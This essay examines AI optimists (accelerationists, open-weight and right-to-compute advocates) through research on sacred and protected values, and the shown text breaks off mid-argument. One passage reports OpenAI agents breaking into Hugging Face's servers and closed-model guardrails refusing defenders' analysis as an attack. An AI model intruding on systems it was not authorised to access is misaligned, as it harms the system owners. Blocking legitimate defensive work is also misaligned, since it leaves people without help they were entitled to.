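# Progress, open source and freedom to compute as sacred values among AI optimists

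## Who the AI optimists are and what they defend

AI optimists believe that fast or open development of artificial intelligence does more good than harm. They come from several groups with separate histories. Accelerationists, backed by a number of wealthy investors, want technology, and AI above all, to develop as fast as possible. Programmers from the free-software and open-source movements want code that anyone may use and change. A newer set of companies and researchers publish AI models for anyone to download. Campaigners for a "right to compute" want laws that limit government restrictions on lawful use of computers. The optimists' usual opponents, known as the safety camp, think that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe and favour caution or limits.

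AI optimists defend technological progress, open release of software and models, and freedom to compute. Most people who care about these things would admit that each has drawbacks, but some optimists talk as if no drawback could count. Psychologists call a value sacred when a community treats it as beyond comparison or exchange with ordinary goods such as money or convenience.

### The accelerationists and their investors

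Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", started on Twitter. In "Tech Strikes Back", an early history of the movement published in *The New Atlantis*, Nadia Asparouhova dates its launch to May 2022, with a post from an account named Beff Jezos. The man behind the account had joined a large technology company to work on machine learning and disliked it there. During the pandemic he began joining late-night voice chats with a handful of other pseudonymous users, many of whom also worked in Big Tech and felt the same. He later said he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". The name is a jab at effective altruism, a utilitarian movement that aims to do the most good and has close ties to the field of AI safety.

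Forbes revealed his identity as Guillaume Verdon in December 2023, against his wishes. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he went from quantum computing at Google to co-founding Extropic, a startup that had by then raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for AI models. The best-known accelerationist therefore also has a financial interest in acceleration.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), two months after the launch. They start from physics, arguing that life is matter that has arranged itself to capture energy from its surroundings, that the universe favours arrangements that do this better, and that intelligence speeds the process up. They see markets as a form of intelligence because competition moves resources towards whoever uses them best. In their view, no regulator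 can model a system that complicated, and heavy regulation removes the variety that adaptation needs. They conclude that society should let the market discover what a new technology is good for, and they describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

Outsiders tend to simplify the movement's views. Fortune (2023) summarized them as the belief that the only ethical course is to push technology forward almost regardless of the consequences. That is probably a fair description of much of what accelerationists post, but the founders have also said several times that they support work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human welfare. Asparouhova reports that they object to being guided by fear.

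The movement owes much of its reach to investors. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, both took an interest early. Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" is the best-known statement of the wider mood. The investor Joe Lonsdale had Verdon on his podcast, and Lonsdale's site presents e/acc as an antidote to decades of dystopian science fiction. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, is suspicious of this pattern. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she points out that Silicon Valley's philosophies often suit the financial interests of the people who adopt them, and she makes the same complaint about effective altruism.

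Techno-optimism also has a quieter wing, where few people would describe progress as the will of the universe. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a "science of progress" that would study how living standards rise. The people who took up that call mostly work to remove institutional obstacles to things like housing, clean energy and research, often with government agencies.

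### Closed models, open weights and open source

Much of the dispute about openness concerns model weights. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. There are billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does well on its training material, and the adjusted numbers hold what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer uses them in a series of calculations on the user's text. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware therefore has a working copy of the model, while everyone else has to go through somebody who does.

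| | What the developer releases | What a user can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Access to a model on the company's own systems | Send requests, within limits that the company sets | Claude, ChatGPT |
| Open weights | The weights | Download the model, run it privately, retrain it on new data | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash |
| Open source | The weights, the training code, and the training data or a detailed account of it | All of that, and also study how the developer made the model | Olmo |

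The distinction here between open weights and open source comes from Katie Steen-James's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), published by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. She illustrates it with Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched what the model memorised and forgot, which was possible only because Ai2 had released the data as well as the weights. Journalists often use "open source" more loosely, for any downloadable model, and The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) warns that there is no single accepted definition of an "open" model and that licences vary widely.

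The most important distinction for risk is between closed models and all others. A company that runs a closed model can see what people do with it. CBS News reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot monitor or ban users, and users can remove the model's safeguards. But safeguards also hinder legitimate work. AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on closed models misclassified the defenders' analysis as an attack.

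### The movements for openness

The open-source tradition is much older than the AI debate. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, began the free-software movement in 1983 as a moral cause, and in 1998 a group of programmers founded the Open Source Initiative, partly to make a more practical case to businesses. Both defend the freedom to use, study, modify and share software without asking permission. Supporters of this tradition have also fought with governments. The United States once classed cryptographic code as a munition and controlled its export, and, as Asparouhova recounts, technologists campaigned for the right to send it across borders.

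Advocates of open weights are a more recent and more commercial group. They usually cite price, competition and control over one's own data. In July 2026 many of them signed an open letter to American policymakers. It had 25 company signatures when Lichtenberg (2026) reported on it and 235 nine days later, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The practice they defend is already widespread. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight policy, reports more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face.

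Not everyone who publishes weights does so out of conviction. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source in July 2026. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Xi also asked for security and "controllability" in the same speech, and that the government has not yet settled how to balance these aims. Openness in China therefore looks more like a policy that officials could revise than a conviction.

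### The right-to-compute campaigners

The newest group works mainly in American state legislatures. Its central idea, in the words of the campaign site RightToCompute.ai, is that a computer is an extension of "the human capacity to think, a fundamental human right". The Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* quotes this line with approval. On this view, a limit on computing resembles a limit on thought or speech, and a government that wants one has to justify it.

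Montana passed the first right-to-compute law. Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. Pluribus News reported that the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank whose board includes Zolnikov. Under the act, the state may restrict computing only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest in public health or safety. Legislators in Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina took up similar bills in 2026, and the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* urges Michigan to follow. Gizmodo was more critical, remarking that the laws arrived at a convenient time for large corporations racing to build data centres.

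### Overlapping groups, separate causes

Verdon combines these causes. He wants progress as fast as possible, argues that open-source AI needs no regulation, and has discussed with Reason magazine a "Second Amendment for AI", an analogy with the American right to bear arms. He also wants no single corporation or government to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas.

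But accelerationism does not require openness. The founders' *Notes* praise competition and experiment but do not mention releasing code or weights, so an engineer at a fast-moving closed laboratory can agree with every line. Much of the early circle came from large technology companies. OpenAI and Google both signed the July letter for open weights while keeping their flagship models closed.

Open-source advocates have reasons to distrust the companies that now promote openness. Steen-James welcomes open weights, but she argues that if a developer withholds the data and code, users can't find out why a model gave a particular answer or whether to trust it. Most of the models in the current debate don't meet her standard.

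The optimists also disagree about safety rules. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is currently the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Right-to-compute campaigners hold up Montana's act as a model, but it requires a way to return AI-controlled systems to human control and an annual review of risks. The optimists and the safety camp also overlap. Willison lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among 1,324 employees of AI companies who asked in July 2026 for tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. OpenAI signed the letter for open weights that same summer. Anthropic refused to sign it but insisted that it had never called for a ban on open weights.

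### Weighing openness and refusing to

Belonging to a group, then, does not show whether people hold openness or progress sacred. Their answers about cases where openness could cause harm are better evidence, and two positions among the optimists show the contrast.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress exempt the leading laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, "once those models pass independent risk evaluations". The proposal strongly favours openness but still takes harm into account, since a model that failed its evaluation would stay closed.

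Asparouhova describes the open-source programmers of the late 1990s and early 2000s as adamant that nobody should restrict how others used their free code or hold its authors liable for what users did. No evaluation would make a difference under that position, because it rules out restrictions and liability whatever the result.

These statements alone don't show that the Manhattan Institute is reasonable and the programmers are dogmatic. The programmers were talking about ordinary software, which could do less damage than a powerful AI model might. They may also have considered the question once, decided that authors cannot police every use of their code, and adopted a flat rule because judging case by case would work worse. Conversely, an advocate can endorse risk evaluations in principle and then find fault with every evaluation that a model fails. How people would respond if the harm turned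 out larger than they expected is better evidence of whether they are dogmatic than a single statement.

How much weight an optimist's word deserves depends on whether they would say something different if the facts were different. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that publishing a certain model would be dangerous, and an advocate testifies that it is safe. If the advocate vouches for nine in ten safe models and only two in ten dangerous ones, the testimony should lower the legislator's estimate to about 9%. If the advocate would vouch for any model, the estimate should stay at 30%, however sincere or expert the advocate is. The same reasoning applies to a safety campaigner who would call every model dangerous. In either case, the legislator can still check the data and arguments a witness brings without relying on the witness's word.

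## What makes a value sacred, and how it differs from a strong preference, a useful rule or an interest

An advocate who would defend the open release of any model may hold openness sacred, may own shares in a company that profits from open models, or may have concluded that officials can't tell a dangerous release from a safe one. All of these can lead to the same testimony, so a flat refusal to compromise isn't enough to show that somebody holds a value sacred. Psychologists have studied such refusals for about three decades, mostly on subjects outside computing, such as organ sales, old forests and endangered fish.

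### Sacred values and protected values

The usual definition of a sacred value comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-workers. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) say that people refuse to trade such a value because their moral community gives it "infinite or transcendental significance". Their examples are both religious and secular, and include fundamentalists' faith in God, the belief in racial equality and "the radical libertarian commitment to the autonomy of the individual". The libertarian example is close to the ideas of the right-to-compute campaigners, but it appears only in a footnote, and the experiments tested the other two far more thoroughly.

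Government agencies want to know how much people value a forest or a species so that they can weigh it against other uses of money, but some people answer that no amount would be enough. Baron and Spranca (1997) studied this problem from the perspective of decision research in *Protected Values*. They call a value protected when a person resists trading it for other values, especially economic ones. They suggest that such a value expresses an absolute rule about actions, so someone with a protected value for old forests objects to the felling itself as well as the loss of the trees. If that is right, such people would be expected to care little about how many trees are at stake, feel a personal obligation, get angry at a proposed trade, and persuade themselves that no trade is necessary. In five experiments, each of these tendencies went together with refusal to trade.

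Protected and sacred values overlap a great deal, but a person can hold a protected value alone, while a sacred value belongs to a community whose members hold one another to it. This difference matters in political movements, where much of the pressure on a person comes from their own side.

Economists describe an ordinary preference by its rate of exchange. Someone who likes a quiet street may accept a bar on the corner for £100 a month off the rent. For a protected value, the rate is infinite, because no amount of the other good is enough (Baron and Leshner, *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, 2000). Expected value is the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability, and infinity times one in ten million is still infinity. Taken literally, then, a person who gave a forest infinite worth would have to refuse a one-in-ten-million risk to it as firmly as they would refuse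 to burn it down, and would have to spend all their time and money on protecting it.

Nobody acts as if a sacred value had infinite worth. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, give the example of a parent who puts infinite value on a child but would presumably still not break into a closed drugstore to get a thermometer. So it makes more sense to treat "sacred" as a description of how people talk and react than as a very large value they assign to something.

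Researchers usually identify protected values by describing an action and asking people whether they do not oppose it, find it acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or find it unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer counts as having a protected value. Iliev and colleagues report that about a third of the Northwestern University undergraduates in their studies gave that answer about abortion.

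### How people defend a sacred value

Tetlock and colleagues proposed a model of how people react when someone threatens a sacred value. Suppose a hospital director wonders aloud whether to pay for a child's operation or buy better equipment. Under this model, observers who hold children's lives sacred will judge him cruel or irrational, feel anger and contempt, and want to punish him. They will also be angry at colleagues who heard him and did nothing, because a community that lets such remarks pass has stopped defending the value.

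If a hospital administrator takes a long time to choose between saving a child's life and spending the money on other hospital needs, Tetlock and colleagues' model predicts more outrage, even if he chooses the child. They explain this with the phrase "to compare is to destroy". For example, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in money has already shown that he isn't much of a friend.

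In the last part of the model, a person who considers the trade feels tainted and tries to make up for it, for example by volunteering for a cause that affirms the value. The researchers call this moral cleansing, and they expected it even in people who had rejected the trade after a moment's thought.

All this applies to taboo trade-offs, in which someone proposes to exchange a sacred thing for an ordinary one. A hospital director who has one donor liver and two dying children who need it faces a tragic trade-off, between two sacred things. According to the model, observers will respect him more if he thinks long and hard about the choice.

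### The experiments of 2000

Tetlock and colleagues tested the model in five experiments. In the first, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected those who were consistently conservative, liberal, Marxist socialist or libertarian. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food or a house, and nine that the researchers classed as taboo, including votes, organs and adoption rights. The outrage score combined anger, harsh judgements of anyone who would permit the trade, and a wish to avoid that person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the score averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones.

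One question was about a student politician who refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. Students who reacted more angrily to the trades also tended to judge this politician more harshly, but the correlation was modest (0.36).

The libertarians hardly minded any of the trades, though the result is fragile because there were only 12 of them. Their written comments suggested that they could also get angry, in their case at "moral busy bodies" who invent injuries to third parties to justify regulation. People who are calm about other people's taboos may therefore have different taboos of their own.

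The researchers also asked the students whether they would help to fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they saw the list of trades and half afterwards. Average willingness was 4.35 among liberals who had not yet seen the list and 5.68 among those who had. For conservatives the figures were 4.48 and 5.46.

In the second experiment, each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital manager, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the taboo versions, the operation would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick boy. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long thought. The table shows the average outrage at Robert, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

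| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny rather than $1,000,000 | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| $1,000,000 rather than Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny rather than the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| The other boy rather than Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert chose Johnny over the money, people were more than twice as outraged at him if he had needed time to decide. When he had to choose between two boys, people judged him more favorably if he took his time. An ordinary dislike of bad decisions would not produce this pattern, since Robert made the same good choice of Johnny over the money whether he decided quickly or slowly.

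The evidence for cleansing is weaker. Readers of the taboo stories were more willing than readers of the tragic ones to help a campaign for organ donation (4.88 against 4.06), but they had only read about a trade. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that the story might instead have persuaded people that hospitals needed more resources for desperately ill patients.

They came closer to testing the people who make such decisions in an experiment where 330 people played insurance agents and set fire-insurance prices. Some learned afterwards that the high-risk neighbourhoods were mostly Black. Of these, participants with liberal views on race then lowered their price by an average of $190, compared with $22 for the others. Liberals who learned of the link also showed more interest in activities such as a rally for racial equality than liberals who did not.

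The other two experiments dealt with facts and hypotheses that people refuse to use. In one, 199 students judged an insurance executive who sold only in low-risk towns, and liberals condemned him most harshly when the towns he avoided were mostly Black. They said it would be wrong to use the risk figures even if they were true, though they disputed the figures no more than other students did. In the other, 225 students considered "what if" claims about the life of Jesus, for example that he would not have died on the cross if Pilate had refused to order it. Christian fundamentalists averaged 5.40 for outrage on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.31 for fundamentalists who judged the same kind of reasoning about ordinary people.

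People can therefore defend a sacred value without getting any facts wrong, by declaring a fact irrelevant. This is harder to spot than denying the fact.

The five experiments relied heavily on students responding to short stories, and the cleansing scores measure only what people said they would do. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a community may declare a value infinite while its members' choices suggest otherwise.

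### How firm the refusals are

Absolute refusals are common outside the laboratory too. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. They counted an opponent of genetically engineered food as consequence-insensitive if the person said it should be prohibited regardless of the risks and benefits. This was true of 93.1% of opponents in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States.

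The consequence-insensitive opponents differed from other opponents in ways that suggest their answer was not careless. They were more likely to say that the amount made no difference and to see the prohibition as universal, less willing to eat the food, and more willing to campaign against it.

Still, people who give this answer are predicting how they would respond to any possible evidence, and they may be bad at that. Baron and Leshner tested such statements in seven experiments. In one, they asked people whether eight harmful actions, such as causing the extinction of fish species, could ever be acceptable, and then told some of them to imagine a benefit great enough to justify the action. Among participants who did this for half the actions, the share of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those actions and barely changed on the others, from 46% to 47%.

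Protected values may be a little firmer than Baron and Leshner's description of them as "strong opinions, weakly held". In another of their experiments, people could think of a counterexample for only 34% of the absolutes that the researchers challenged, and they then gave up 40% of those. They also gave up 5% of the rest, so about five in six absolutes survived a single challenge.

An experiment about an imaginary new wheat directly tested whether people treat protected values as infinite. Participants played regulators who learned the probability of a benefit, such as less child malnutrition, and of a harm, such as rare deaths from allergy or the loss of a wild plant. When the benefit was certain, people who said they would accept no harm at all still approved the wheat in 43% of cases if the probability of harm was 1 in 10,000,000, and in 7.5% if it was 1 in 10. People without a protected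 value approved it in 85.5% and 33.7% of cases, respectively.

People in the first group would never have approved if the harm had infinite weight for them. But Baron and Leshner recognised that these people may have rounded a tiny probability down to zero, so a further experiment also varied the number of harms, from 1 to 125. People responded to the number about as much when a protected value was at stake as when none was.

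Opposition can also weaken when the trade is described differently. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade once it looks like a routine or tragic one. Iliev and colleagues describe one of his experiments, in which opponents of organ markets learned that sales would take place only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell their own. Afterward, 40% of those who had held sacred values against such markets changed their minds.

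People who want restrictions on AI models usually talk about deaths rather than money, so the trade they propose is closer to a tragic one. An advocate of open weights who agrees to hold back a model that would help to kill people does not treat openness as absolute. The same advocate might still treat openness as sacred against profit or convenience, and be furious if offered money to give it up.

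Offering payment can increase opposition to a compromise over a sacred value. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki published experiments with Israelis and Palestinians on hypothetical compromises over disputed issues that many of them held sacred. Among those who held the issues sacred, adding a material incentive to a deal increased violent opposition to it, while a symbolic concession by the other side on something it held sacred reduced that opposition. A better offer for an ordinary good should make refusal less likely, so increased opposition to a better offer is some of the clearest evidence that a value is sacred.

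The evidence about quantity is the least settled. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, gave 74 undergraduates three problems, including one about a dam that threatens 20 species of fish. Opening the dam would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half the students named the largest downstream loss at which they would still open it. The others said yes or no to opening it at losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

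With the open question, students who held more protected values accepted smaller losses (a correlation of −0.57), which researchers usually read as neglect of the numbers. With the series, they accepted larger losses (a correlation of 0.38), as if they cared more than others about the total number saved. Bartels and Medin think that an open question makes people consider whether they may act at all, while a series of options makes them expect to strike a balance. They borrow an analogy from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a person is reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but, after deciding to sell, insists on the best price out of the same respect for it.

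The samples were small, and Baron has objected that an answer at either end of the series may reflect a simple preference for acting or not acting. Even so, it would be unwise to conclude that someone is indifferent to the size of a harm after asking in only one way.

The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman draws a related contrast in his book *The Cost of Conviction* (2025). People can frame a decision around the actions their sacred values permit or around the consequences of each option. Evidence from the dam problem suggests that a small change in the question can shift a person part of the way from one frame to the other.

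But people with protected values can also be harder to sway. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, gave participants environmental problems and described the outcomes in either positive or negative terms. The wording strongly affected participants with few protected values but had no effect on those with strong ones. A fixed commitment can therefore make people harder to manipulate as well as harder to persuade by argument.

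### Four things that look like a sacred value

Someone with a very strong preference would still give it up for enough in return, even if nobody is likely to offer that much. A woman who refuses £500,000 for her grandmother's cottage might take £5 million, and she won't think worse of the estate agent for asking. Baron and Leshner note that people who stop calling a value absolute may still hold it very strongly and demand a large benefit before they sacrifice it. So an advocate who concedes that some harm would justify a restriction may be thinking only of a disaster far larger than any that seems likely.

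A useful rule is harder to tell apart from a sacred value, because its holder may also refuse every exception. Utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by their consequences, have long accepted that always following a rule can be best when true exceptions are rare and hard to recognise. Baron and Leshner give the example of terrorism. Most terrorists believe they serve the greater good, but in hindsight essentially none did, so it is better never to commit terrorism even when it seems worthwhile.

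The case for a flat rule depends on error rates. Suppose a library never removes a book on request, and 10 of the 1,000 requests it receives each year are justified. A committee that judged each request would spot 8 of those 10 but would also wrongly remove 99 of the other 990 books. If a justified removal does five times as much good as a wrongful removal does harm, the committee would do 40 units of good and 99 of harm, so the library is right to keep its rule. If a better committee still spotted the 8 but wrongly removed only 20 books, the balance would be 40 to 20 and the library should drop the rule. A librarian who had kept the rule because it worked would then agree to drop it, but one who holds the collection sacred would still refuse.

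Baron and Leshner offered their participants a reason of this kind, that worthwhile exceptions exist but people can't recognise them. Participants chose it in 9% of cases, and in 38% they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. This reasoning therefore seems uncommon among ordinary respondents. It is probably more common among people who have argued about policy for years, as many open-source campaigners have, so a critic who assumes their rules are dogma may miss a good argument.

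A commercial interest leads people to defend whatever makes them money. In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, Baron separates self-interested goals from what he calls moralistic ones, which concern how other people should behave regardless of what those people want. He argues that a single vote has almost no effect on the voter's own fortunes, so voters lose little by following their moral beliefs. Research suggests that moral beliefs predict votes better than narrow self-interest does. The same reasoning should apply to ordinary people who post about AI or write to their legislators.

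It doesn't cover an investor with millions in an AI company, for whom one change in the law could be worth a fortune. Even that investor may not be motivated only by money, because people often go into business to pursue something they already believe in. The two motives can be told apart only when belief and profit conflict, because until then the investor would say the same things for either reason.

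A bargaining pose is a negotiator's claim that something is non-negotiable, made to get a better deal. Baron and Leshner describe this as a frequent ploy. They expect negotiators to drop such demands even more readily than participants in their experiments dropped their refusals, because both sides in a negotiation expect some exaggeration at the start. Posing can't explain much of the survey evidence, since someone filling in a questionnaire has nobody to bargain with. It more plausibly explains what lobbyists say while a bill can still be amended.

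### Five questions

Five questions help to tell these commitments apart. The table gives the answer that one would expect in each case.

| Question | Sacred value | Strong preference | Useful rule | Commercial interest | Bargaining pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any stated harm at which the person would yield? | None, or only harm to something else sacred | Yes, a very large one | Yes, if people could reliably recognise the exception | Yes, once the harm costs the person more than the value earns | Yes, but the person won't say so yet |
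| Does the size of the harm matter? | Often not, though it depends on how one asks | Yes | Yes, when setting the rule | Mainly if the person bears the harm | Yes, in private |
| Is merely raising the trade treated as an offence? | Yes | No | No, though the person may refuse to reargue each case | Rarely, except for show | In public, perhaps |
| Does a compensating offer soften or harden the position? | Hardens it | Softens it, if large enough | Neither; better judgement of cases softens it | Softens it | Softens it |
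| Does the commitment survive when it costs its holder? | Usually | Up to a point | Yes, while the rule works | No | Not once the bargaining is over |

No single answer is decisive. Someone who accepts a tragic trade may still refuse to give up the value for ordinary goods. People also break sincere commitments. Baron and Leshner mention people who want to save endangered species but buy products whose manufacture pollutes the environment, and they think the guilt these people feel is a sign that the value is real. Failing to make a sacrifice for a value is therefore weaker evidence about whether someone holds it than making one, since someone who repeatedly gives up money for a cause is unlikely to be in it for the money.

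Most of the evidence about public figures will be incomplete. Outsiders can see whether an advocate attacks people for raising a question, and sometimes whether the advocate has suffered a loss for the position. They can seldom find out what offer or harm would change the advocate's mind unless somebody has asked. Answers to these questions also don't establish whether the value is good or whether the beliefs around it are true.

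An invented case shows how the questions can be used together. Ines leads a group of volunteers who publish a model that can imitate any voice from a short recording, and anyone can download the weights. Criminals have begun using it to impersonate people's grandsons on the phone and ask for money. A banking association wants the group to hold back new versions until banks can detect the fakes. Ines announces that the group will never hold anything back.

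A journalist asks her what level of fraud would change her mind, and she says that none would. He then asks her to imagine a gang that uses cloned voices of parents to lure children out of school. She thinks for a while and says that she would hold back a version if that were happening and a delay would stop it. So some harm would make her yield, though she had not thought of it until the journalist pressed her.

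The journalist then asks Ines for the largest number of extra frauds she would accept, and she replies that numbers have nothing to do with it. When he offers her a list of numbers, she says she would release a version that led to 10 or 100 extra frauds a month, but not one that led to 10,000. The size of the harm does matter to her, although her first answer implied that it didn't.

Ines is less flexible within the group. When Tom, a volunteer, suggests discussing a two-week delay, she tells him that anyone who would consider it should find another project. She is then cold towards two members who heard him and kept quiet.

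Then the banks offer the group $200,000 a year in return for short delays. Ines had told a friend that a week would hardly matter, but now she opposes a delay of any length and publishes the offer, calling it an attempted bribe. A year later she turns down a well-paid job because the company keeps its models closed.

Ines holds openness sacred. Proposing the trade offends her, offers of money harden her position, and she makes sacrifices for her commitment. Yet her "never" was inaccurate, since she would give up some openness to protect children. Tom might reasonably conclude that he can't discuss delays with her, but good evidence of the kidnappings would probably change her mind.

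Ines could have made the same speeches out of self-interest. Suppose she owned a company that rented out servers to run the model, and a rival downloaded the weights and undercut her prices. If she then closed the next version, her business interest would explain her conduct better than reverence for openness.

Or suppose she told the banks that outsiders had asked the group to hold back six earlier versions, and that five of those requests had turned out to be groundless. Suppose she also said she would accept the rulings of an independent panel with a good record. Then she would be following a useful rule, and the banks would get further by helping to set up the panel than by raising their offer.

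## Technological progress as a sacred value

Nobody has asked the leading accelerationists the five questions under controlled conditions, so the evidence comes from their public writing and statements. Some treat progress as valuable in itself, others defend it by what it does for people, and most do both together.

### From physics to duty

Beff Jezos and bayeslord based the founding notes of e/acc on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. Living things take in free energy (energy that can do work) and give it off as heat, which raises the entropy, or disorder, of their surroundings. The founders infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, and they want e/acc to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process. The idea has spread well beyond physicists, and the post *The predictive power of dissipative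 adaptation* calls it "memetically sticky".

The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It gives the ratio of the chance that a process runs forwards to the chance that it runs in reverse. The ratio is e raised to the power W/kT, where W is the energy the process wastes and kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion. If a process wastes ten times that energy, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to run forwards as backwards. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reversal, so it doesn't show which of two different futures is more likely. A growing forest and a forest fire both give off heat and are both hard to undo, and the theorem doesn't imply that the growth is more likely than the fire.

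Thermodynamics doesn't set a speed either. It gives the direction in which a reaction tends to run, while kinetics deals with the rate. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen can sit in a flask for years or explode in a moment. An accelerationist therefore needs a reason from outside physics to prefer the faster option.

Even a perfect physical argument would not explain why anyone should help the universe along. One reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed newer living things. Verdon, the man behind the Beff Jezos account, offered a partial answer in a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold. He said that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that the capture of free energy is a much better measure of a civilisation's progress. But weight and temperature are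 also objective physical quantities, and that does not make them measures of progress.

It is hard to know how literally to take this. Reason quotes a post from Verdon's Beff Jezos account about building a "conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", but the account's name is a joke about Amazon's founder, so the post may be partly humorous too. Verdon was more earnest with the physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts Manifold. Hsu asked what he would say to people who think no successor, however impressive, could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution had selected for it, but that one has to step outside the game. He wants a "substrate-agnostic" morality, in which it makes no difference whether a mind runs on cells or on chips. The founding notes had already disclaimed any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon's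 position is the clearest case of an accelerationist valuing progress apart from its benefits to people, although he also hopes that AI will give people longer and better lives.

Verdon also told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. If that were strictly true, he would have nothing to campaign against. He seems to mean that opponents can only make the journey worse, because he went on to argue for avoiding "unnecessary suffering on the way there". That argument seems inconsistent with his doubts about treating suffering as a quantity.

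The founders object to heavy regulation on practical grounds, arguing that it removes the variety a society needs to adapt. They cite Fisher's theorem, which relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. Verdon still makes this case, and accuses the safety camp of "killing variance" to feel in control. It is a reasonable argument for letting many firms try many things. But selection works by eliminating the less fit, so it needs survivors. Other firms can learn from one firm's fatal mistake, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone. The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI could cause such a mistake, and Fisher's theorem can't settle that.

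### Growth as the source of everything good

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) makes an economic case for technological progress. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but that populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so technology is the only lasting source. He adds that "everything good is downstream of growth".

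If that is right, giving up growth for something else never looks worthwhile, because growth produces whatever one would get in return. Someone who reasons this way can refuse every such trade without holding anything sacred. The argument is weak where it moves from growth in general to a particular technology. Governments phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and their economies kept growing. Andreessen himself writes that "change only happens on the margin", which is a good reason to judge each restriction by what would be lost and what it would prevent.

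Andreessen relies on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. He concludes that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio". But the estimate concerns how the gains are divided and doesn't measure harms to other people, such as pollution from a factory.

Besides making economic arguments, Andreessen writes that advancing technology is among the most virtuous things people can do, and he borrows the idea of a "duty to be optimistic" from the physicist David Deutsch. This duty differs from Verdon's because Deutsch thinks the future is open and people are responsible for it, while Verdon thinks progress will happen whatever anyone does. Andreessen's firm reissued its podcast about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen 2023), on 1 January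 2026.

### "A form of murder"

The manifesto's most notorious lines hold that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which a prevented AI could have averted are "a form of murder". Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI could prevent many deaths, for example from disease, car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.
2. Slowing AI would delay the systems that could do this, or stop them from existing.
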